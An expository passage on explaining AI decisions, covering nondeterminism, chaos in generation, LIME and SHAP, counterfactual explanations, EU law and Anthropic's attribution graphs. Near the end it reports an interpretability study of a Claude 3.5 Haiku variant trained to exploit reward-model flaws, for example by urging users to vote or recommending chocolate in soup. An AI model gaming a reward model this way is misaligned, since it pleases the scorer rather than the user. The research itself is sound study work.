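The original server always gave the same results for the same set of requests, so it was deterministic from the operator's side, but it looked random to users because they couldn't see one another's requests. A user who wonders why her answer said "New York City" has a data problem in Scheall's sense. The operator might find in the server's logs that the batch size made the difference. That explanation would have nothing to do with Feynman, but it would be a correct and very short answer to her question.

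Accuracy can vary as well as wording. In 2025 Jiayi Yuan and colleagues reported that a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, again at temperature zero, could vary by up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length when they changed only the number and type of graphics chips and the batch size. To reduce this variation, they stored the weights in the usual short format but calculated with more digits, which makes rounding errors too small to matter in most near-ties.

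In other tests, most final answers stayed the same when the batch size changed. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave an ordinary 7-billion-weight model 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. The model always chose the most likely token. It solved 89% of the problems and changed its final answer on only 2.3%. Three reasoning models, which wrote out their thinking with randomly chosen tokens, changed between 10% and 22% of their answers. But no answer changed in the 477 cases where one of these models finished within its length limit at both batch sizes. Jones warns against generalizing this zero rate to all completed reasoning, because one model changed 17% of its answers in a smaller test with a longer limit. Still, the result fits the earlier examples in which a pattern stays the same while the details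 change, since many different texts can lead to the same correct answer.

### Is this chaos?

At each step of ordinary text generation, the software keeps one token and discards all the scores. A small difference in the scores, such as a rounding error, therefore disappears from the text unless it changes which token is chosen, in which case it can change the rest of an essay. This resembles the butterfly effect but doesn't fit it well, because tiny differences in a chaotic process keep growing, at an average rate given by the Lyapunov exponent.

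Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined what happens inside the network before that choice. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt in two models, with 8 and 20 billion weights, and found three regimes. The smallest changes were lost in rounding and left the output identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes survived, but rounding errors determined their effect, so the output varied erratically. With still larger changes, the output responded to the change itself rather than to the rounding. Calculating with more digits moved the boundaries between the regimes, but all three remained.

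To test whether the erratic regime could affect a decision, researchers adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. They then tried a grid of changes no larger than one part in 100 million. The top-scoring token changed on about 16% of the steps between neighboring grid points, and the points where each token scored highest formed hundreds of separate patches. Repeating the arithmetic was the only way to explain why a given point fell in one patch rather than another.

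But Islam and colleagues had to construct that near-tie. In their other tests, one token usually had a clear lead, and the tiny changes moved the network's final internal state very little. They suggest that rounding may account for many failures in systems where several language models work together, but their experiments didn't test this. When they averaged 100 calculations with slightly different noise, the erratic behaviour largely disappeared and the measured sensitivity came close to its theoretical value. This suggests a fairly smooth process with rounding noise on top of it, rather than chaos in the usual sense. In the logistic map, by contrast, averaging would not recover a prediction lost to sensitive dependence.

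Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed the differences through whole answers. They used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, always took the most probable token, and compared runs whose prompts differed by a tiny numerical change. At first both runs produced the same words. The difference was present only in the network's internal state, where it sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, it changed which token the model chose, and the two runs diverged rapidly. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

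An exponential curve fitted these results poorly, so Jaca and colleagues measured how many tokens it took for the two texts to differ. They also limited how far back in the text the model could use. With a window of moderate length, the altered prompt fell outside the window before it had changed any choice of token, and the two texts never differed. This is good evidence that the altered prompt's effect persists because the model has access to earlier text.

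Jaca's group interprets the jumps, together with other patterns in the internal states, as signs of chaos. They acknowledge that the standard measures need care in such a system and that they followed whole answers in only one model. Their evidence for sensitivity is strong, but the case for chaos is weaker. Once one token has changed, the difference between the two runs is no longer tiny, and it is not surprising that they continue different texts differently. A ball balanced on the ridge of a roof is a better comparison than the weather, because a breath of air may decide which side the ball rolls down but makes no difference for most of its path.

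Picking one token at each step discards small differences, and Jones found much clearer chaos without that step. Some recent methods skip it and feed the model a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Jones studied a simplified version of this loop, whose only input was a fixed prompt and the latest blend. Depending on the temperature and on a constant push to the model's internal state, the loop either settled into repetition, such as "is it is it", or wandered without ever repeating. In the wandering loops, small differences grew exponentially.

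Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops of one small model twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and in 7 of the repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at roughly the step given by the formula for the prediction horizon. If differences grow at a rate of 0.3 per step, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1% after ln(10¹⁴)/0.3, or about 107 steps. These runs used very precise arithmetic, but in the less precise number format common in practice, nearly all the loops of both kinds separated within a step or two.

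This shows that a trained language model can take part in a chaotic process, but Jones states that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system. Prompts with chaotic loops led to more errors in multiplication, but the difference disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems, so chaos in the loop did not turn out to be a sign of unreliable answers.

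### What exact repeatability leaves unchanged

Jones also ran the loops with the batches arranged identically both times, and every pair of runs matched to the last bit. When he then added a tiny difference by hand, it grew in the chaotic loops just as before. Fixing the order of addition had removed an accidental source of differences, but the chaotic loops still magnified differences from other sources. The same must be true of He's repaired server. It will give the same account of Feynman every time, but the two ways of naming his birthplace are still almost equally likely, and a trivial change to the prompt could change which one it uses.

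An investigator who fixes the random seed, the software and the order of floating-point additions can replay a model's decision exactly, then change one word of the prompt and see what the model would have decided. This avoids Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that we cannot observe the same case both with and without a change.

A borderline decision may look settled because it is repeatable. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and the model rejects an application. If the bank replays the decision exactly, it will always get the same words. To find out how close the decision was, the bank would have to rerun the application many times. It could make changes that should not matter, such as adding a space or using a different date format, or it could let the model choose its tokens at random, as researchers do when they resample a model's written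 reasoning. If the model accepts the applicant in 24 of 50 such runs, the bank can truthfully tell her that her case was borderline for this model. It might even find that an extra space would have reversed the decision, but she would learn nothing about her finances from that.

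## Can one prediction be attributed to its inputs?

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know which facts about her counted against her. Developers often answer with a feature attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. A bank could tell her, for example, that her income raised her rating by 0.2 and her debts lowered it by 0.5. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can calculate such scores for any model, because they only need to run it on altered inputs and compare the outputs, without examining its internal steps.

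### LIME

A large network may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but a simple formula may imitate it well for inputs close to a given one, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. To explain why a classifier gave a text a certain label, LIME goes through these steps:

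1. It lists the words in the text, each of which can be present or absent.
2. It makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the output.
4. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, allowing only a few words in it. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

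Ribeiro's group tried LIME on a classifier that sorted internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on new posts. For one post, the words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of its data. Attribution worked well here because it revealed a flaw that anyone could confirm by counting words.

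Ribeiro and colleagues also described where LIME fails. For photographs, it greys out patches instead of deleting words. If a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the label depends on the colour of the whole picture. If the output changes in a complicated way even close to the original input, no linear formula will fit, although LIME can measure how bad the fit is. LIME also generates its variants at random, so a second run may produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

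### SHAP and the Shapley formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP, with the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. Starting with no inputs known, we reveal them one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. The change can depend on the order, so an input's score is its average over all possible orders. For input i out of n, this gives

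φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are over a million possible sets, so in practice programs estimate the scores from a sample. One such program, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with a different set of weights.

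Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, only the Shapley scores satisfy three conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its starting value.
- An input that is absent gets zero.
- If someone changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

These rules for sharing credit are sensible, but none requires the score to show what would have happened if the input had been different.

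Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. Both are on and the output is 1, whereas in the baseline both are off and the output is 0. Starting from the baseline, we switch the inputs on one at a time and score each by the average change it makes across the two possible orders. Under the rule "A and B", switching on A changes nothing if A goes first and raises the output from 0 to 1 if A goes second, so A scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Under the rule "A or B", switching on A raises the output to 1 if A goes first and changes nothing if A goes second, so A again scores 0.5. By symmetry, B scores 0.5 under both rules. But if we switch A off and leave B on, the output falls to 0 under "A and B" and stays at 1 under "A or B". So we can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether switching off only A would change the output.

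Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, distinguish three ways to score an input, and in this example all three give different results:

| How A is scored | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Pure effect: switch on A while B is off | 0 | 1 |
| Partial effect: average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full effect: switch on A while B is on | 1 | 0 |

The full effect is the but-for test. It gives both inputs a score of 0 under "A or B", just as the test counts neither the match nor the lightning as a cause of the forest fire.

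LIME's result depends on the weights it gives the variants. If all four on/off combinations count equally, A's coefficient is 0.5 under both rules. If a variant with one input off counts half as much as the original and the variant with both off counts a quarter as much, the coefficient is 0.67 under "A and B" and 0.33 under "A or B". As the weight of the both-off variant shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 1 and 0 respectively. None of these numbers is wrong, but a rejected applicant who wants to know whether one fact decided her case needs the full effect of that fact.

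### What counts as a missing input?

A model that takes income as an input can't run without a value for it, so computing v(S) requires a way to fill in missing inputs. Suppose, as in the earlier loan example, that two facts a and b are equal for every applicant on record, and that both are 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the rest. The bank's model uses a as its score and ignores b, so an applicant with a = b = 1 scores 1, against an average of 0.5. If we fill in missing inputs with values from randomly chosen applicants, a gets the whole difference of 0.5 and b gets nothing. If we use only applicants who match her on the known inputs, knowing b also determines a, so each gets 0.25.

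Random filling describes what the program uses. Matched filling also credits an input for what it reveals about other inputs, so an input that the program never reads can get a high score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with matched filling, but several of their shortcuts for computing it treat the inputs as independent, which amounts to random filling. Two tools called SHAP can therefore give the same applicant different reasons.

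### When attribution is no better than guessing

It is natural to read a positive score for income as a sign that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that this inference can fail completely. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for a model f and an input x add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

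Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

The problem arises in a model with a single input. Suppose an applicant earns €50,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then fixes the score for income at f(50,000) − f(0). In one model, the output rises steadily from 0.2 at zero to 0.6 at €50,000 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0.2 at zero to 0.8 at €40,000 and then falls, passing 0.6 at €50,000. Both models give income a score of 0.4, but a pay rise would help the applicant under the first and harm her under the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with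 many inputs, because it also covers models in which all the other inputs contribute nothing.

The theorem has two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range around the applicant's own value that she is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a suitable bent line outside it, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. Suppose that she uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with income. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that she correctly answers "rises", and the specificity the lowest probability, over all falling models, that she correctly answers "falls". Then

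sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has 0.5 of each, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but not that a bank is likely to train one. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether they could tell from the attributions how altering one input changed the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and the slope of the output at the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were small, but these results are still good evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem.

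They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to detect whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials give a 92% chance of detecting it. For ten inputs that may matter only in combination, a similar chance requires about 20,000 trials. Direct testing is therefore practical for a question about one or two inputs, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together.

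### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They worried when methods picked out different inputs, ranked them differently or gave the same input opposite effects on the result. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since methods use different scales.

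The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset described defendants rated for their risk of reoffending by COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts. It had only seven inputs, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. With news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 highest-scoring words in the same position. With photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored patches of the image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

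In a separate online study, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and described how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make the models easier to explain, but explanations that agree could still be inaccurate and mislead users.

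More recent work has done more to explain the disagreement than to resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method depends on choices such as the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs, and that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually not well defined. It proposes a ten-item checklist for researchers to report with their scores. The argument is sound for dividing credit among inputs, but whether the output would have changed without A is a well-defined question that anyone can answer by running the model.

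Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement between attributions to two sources, interactions between inputs and statistical dependence among them. Their method splits the possible inputs into regions where both are weak, so that different attributions agree more closely. In the and/or example, if we consider only cases in which B is on, every way of scoring gives A a score of 1 under "A and B" and 0 under "A or B". However, the explanation then holds only for those cases, and a model with many interactions may need many regions.

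Disagreement can also come from the choice of model. Across 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found that models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if they were of different types, such as a linear model and a set of decision trees. In the earlier loan example, one model used 0.8a + 0.2b and the other 0.2a + 0.8b, so an applicant with a = b = 1 scores 1 under either. If both facts average 0.5, SHAP with random filling attributes 0.4 to a and 0.1 to b under the first model, and the reverse under the second. SHAP has made no error, because the models use the facts differently. The reason the bank gives the applicant therefore depends on which of the two equally accurate models it chose.

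### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations should tell people what would have changed the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

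where y′ is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the real input x, and λ controls how strongly the search insists on reaching y′. The person gets an answer to a contrastive question, why she was refused rather than accepted, and the bank doesn't have to reveal its model.

Unlike Shapley scores, counterfactual explanations distinguish "A and B" from "A or B". When both inputs are on, switching off either one changes the output of "A and B", but changing the output of "A or B" requires switching off both. Yet even in a case as simple as "A and B", two equally small changes alter the output, and there is no reason to prefer one of them.

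With numerical inputs, there may be infinitely many changes that would have reversed a decision. Suppose a bank lends whenever income minus debts is at least €30,000, and an applicant earns €30,000 and owes €10,000. She could have got the loan by earning €10,000 more, owing €10,000 less, or any combination totalling €10,000. If the distance measure d adds the changes in euros, all these options tie. If it squares them before adding, a change of €5,000 in each is the smallest. Wachter's group suggested dividing each change by how much that quantity varies among people, which would favour the pay rise if incomes vary more than debts. The same difficulty arose in the election that no single vote decided.

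Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan responded in 2020 with a method that generates several counterfactuals chosen to differ from one another. This gives the applicant more options, but someone still has to decide which to show. If either a smaller debt or a different postcode would have reversed the decision, a bank could truthfully mention the debt and leave out the postcode.

An explanation can correctly describe how a bank's model would have treated an application with a higher income without showing what will happen if the applicant earns more and applies again. If she moves to a better-paid job, she also resets her years with the same employer, which may be another input. The bank may have retrained its model by then.

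### Rudin's case for simple models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of one prediction can reveal about the rest of a model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model could be, given its prediction, to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. A smooth curve with a known slope at one point can still take any value a short distance away, and a counterfactual showing that £45,000 would have been enough doesn't determine what would happen at £46,000.

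These explanations become informative when someone guarantees that the model is simple, for instance that its trees are shallow or its output never changes steeply. A guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant can also be enough. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" without such guarantees. That conclusion is fair for an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everyone else, but too strong for the applicant, who has learned a true fact about her own case.

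The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had drawn a practical conclusion in 2019, that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She argued that an explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, since if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. She also denied that simple models are generally less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful facts. As an example, she gave a list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for

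- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The rule that applied in a given case is an exact explanation of that prediction. Rudin thought that such models should often exist, because if many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

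One reply is that simpler models are less accurate on other tasks. Lundberg and Lee, and Krishna and colleagues, both argue that separate explanations are justified because complex models are often more accurate, and nobody has a short list of rules for recognising faces or translating Portuguese. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a trained network still determines what counts as similar.

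Simple models can also be hard to use. Ribeiro's group noted that nobody can follow a linear model with thousands of inputs. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing the models' mistakes. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, adds that most uses of AI are mundane and that explanations cost money and take computing time. This is compatible with Rudin's proposal, which concerns only high-stakes decisions.

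The existence of many accurate models also weakens her argument, since a simple model can make the kind of arbitrary decision that Cooper's group found. Even so, her case is convincing for loans and criminal records, where the data are tables of facts and simple models often do well. People also have the strongest reason to contest decisions in these areas.

### What European law requires

Philosophers disagree about who is owed an explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that organisations that use AI to govern people owe explanations to the whole political community, because its members must be able to tell whether power is being used legitimately. Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation. A community may learn most from an account of how the system works, but an individual usually also wants to know about her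 own case.

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi drew a similar distinction between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. They were examining the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which entitles people who face certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that this covered only how the system works in general. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in its preamble, which is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people understand and challenge what happened to them.

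The EU Court of Justice addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If the company claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the authority or court in charge, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

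The ruling thus covers the specific result as well as the general method. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A list of Shapley scores would be a weaker answer, because changing one of two inputs with equal scores might have helped the person while changing the other would not.

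Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision, this right can apply even when a person made the final decision. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same category of systems, so it may have little practical effect before those duties apply.

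Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods of explaining single predictions could satisfy Article 86 without further guarantees about the model. Their doubt is most justified if the article requires an explanation that others can check against similar cases. If it requires only the facts that decided one application, a bank that has kept the model and the applicant's data can change those facts one at a time and report which changes would have reversed the decision.

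## Can one answer be traced through a language model's internal computation?

A bank that changes an applicant's data and reruns its model learns what the model does with the new data, but not how it reaches its decision. Researchers with full access to a network can read every weight and every activation (a number the network computes from a particular input). They can also change any part of the network and record all the effects. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists have no such access to a brain.

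A computer could therefore log every step behind one answer, as it could for a cell in Rule 30. But a large model does billions of multiplications for each token, and the log would not show what any of them was for. A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, a process called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and simple units called neurons then process the information at each token. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many of them. So a reader would learn almost nothing about the answer from seeing that a certain neuron had an activation of 2.3.

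### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for finding more readable steps. The method uses a simplified copy of a model to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps through which the model produced one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

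To make the copy, the researchers train a second network to imitate the outputs of the neuron blocks. Its units are called features. Training penalises both errors in the imitation and having many features active at once. In the largest version for Haiku, about 235 of 30 million features are active on a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas.

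This copy is a poor substitute for the original. For the 18-layer model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the prompts on which the original's predictions were most confident. They therefore adjust the copy to each prompt they study. They fix its attention patterns to those of the original and add error terms equal to the difference between the copy's internal values and the original's. These adjustments guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

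Fixing the attention patterns also makes the links between features easy to calculate. If feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to feature t has strength w, the link from s to t is

A = aₛ × w,

and the total input to t is the sum of all its incoming links. The feature becomes active if this total exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" has a threshold of 2. It receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for capitals and 0.3 from an error term. The total is 3.5, so it is active. Without the Texas features the total would be 1.5 and it would be inactive. If the threshold were 1, however, it would have stayed active without them, even though the link from Texas would be just as large. As with Shapley scores for inputs, the size of a contribution doesn't settle whether the output depended on it.

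The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so a program removes the features with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Smaller graphs lose more. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Researchers then label each remaining feature after looking at texts that activate it, and group similar features by hand.

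The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in that model and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

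In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. These two paths met at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained links from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model continue with something that was not a capital. These results answer two contrastive questions. The model answered "Austin" rather than another capital because the prompt mentioned Dallas, and rather than some other kind of word because the prompt asked for a capital.

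The researchers also tested the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a similar graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the Texas features affected the answer, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. It doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer. The interventions are also harsher than a but-for test. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually push it to a negative value, which it never has in normal use, rather than just setting it to zero. Some of the agreement between the interventions' effects and the graph is automatic, because the technique holds part of the network fixed while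 the change takes effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which can't be explained by holding part of the network fixed.

### How often it works, and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved even in those. The cases are good evidence that a model can work in a certain way, but they don't show how often it does.

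One reason for the failures is that the copy is inexact. Its normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. The error appears in a graph as error terms, which have no incoming links, so nobody can trace them further back. In one sample graph, paths that began with the words of the prompt carried 61% of the influence on the output, and the rest came from error terms. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program to search for passwords. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

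A more basic gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. For example, Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces this answer to features that respond to text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features affected the answer, but much of the process remained unclear.

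The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer a question. They are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may have to explain why these features were off. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about Michael Batkin, an invented person, revealed these features, but the researcher has to think of a suitable comparison.

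Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence a graph showed between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on one of switching off the other. When they disturbed the original model and the adjusted copy in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for the long chains usually needed to explain a whole answer.

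Even a perfect graph would not always explain why the model chose one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The supposed flaws included a preference for telling people to call the emergency services whenever the law came up and a preference for encouraging them to vote. When asked about top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. In 50 continuations with randomly chosen tokens, 42% urged the user to report crimes and 56% urged the user to vote. The graph contained features promoting both. When the researchers suppressed the features for the reward model's flaws, the shares fell to 6% and 0%. The graph helps explain why the model was likely to give one of these pieces of advice, but the random choice of tokens determined which one it gave.

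### From one prompt to a general mechanism

The Dallas graph depends on error terms and attention patterns specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that their field aims for a diagram valid for all inputs, and that theirs is valid only locally. Like LIME's linear formula, the adjusted copy is accurate only near one input.

Features can also be too specific to show what different prompts have in common. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. The graphs for these prompts might each include a group labelled "say 'during'", even though the groups contain different features. Larger copies tended to have even narrower features.

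Addition is the best case for a general account, because the researchers could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimated the approximate size of the total while another worked out its last digit. The second path used a feature that responds to sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes totals ending in 5. But even here, the account did not predict every result. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

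Outside such narrow tasks, general maps of the connections between features are hard to read. The direct connection between two features has the same strength for every prompt, but many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Researchers can filter these out by checking which features are active together, but this also hides cases in which one feature regularly prevents another from becoming active.

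Knowing a general mechanism may not be enough to explain a particular answer, because the model may not have used that mechanism to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme before it began a line of verse, and that this choice affected the words leading up to it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the copy of the model used to study it may have lacked the right features.

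The version of Haiku with special training had a general mechanism for exploiting the reward model's flaws, one of which was that it favored recipes with chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that the general mechanism contributed only weakly to this answer, even though it seems to explain it. Most of the influence came through other features for cooking, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. Yet when the researchers suppressed the general mechanism, the answer changed to "vegetables", so its weak contribution was enough to decide the outcome. Without the graph, nobody would have known about the stronger contribution from the cooking features.

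### Do explanations of single cases add up?

Kästner and Crook argue that most work on explaining AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers give different explanations for different users and occasions. LIME scores and counterfactual explanations are typical examples. Kästner and Crook accept that these can explain particular outputs, but deny that any number of them would reveal how the whole system works.

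CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. An attribution method can highlight the label, but that doesn't explain why the network relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's parts found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

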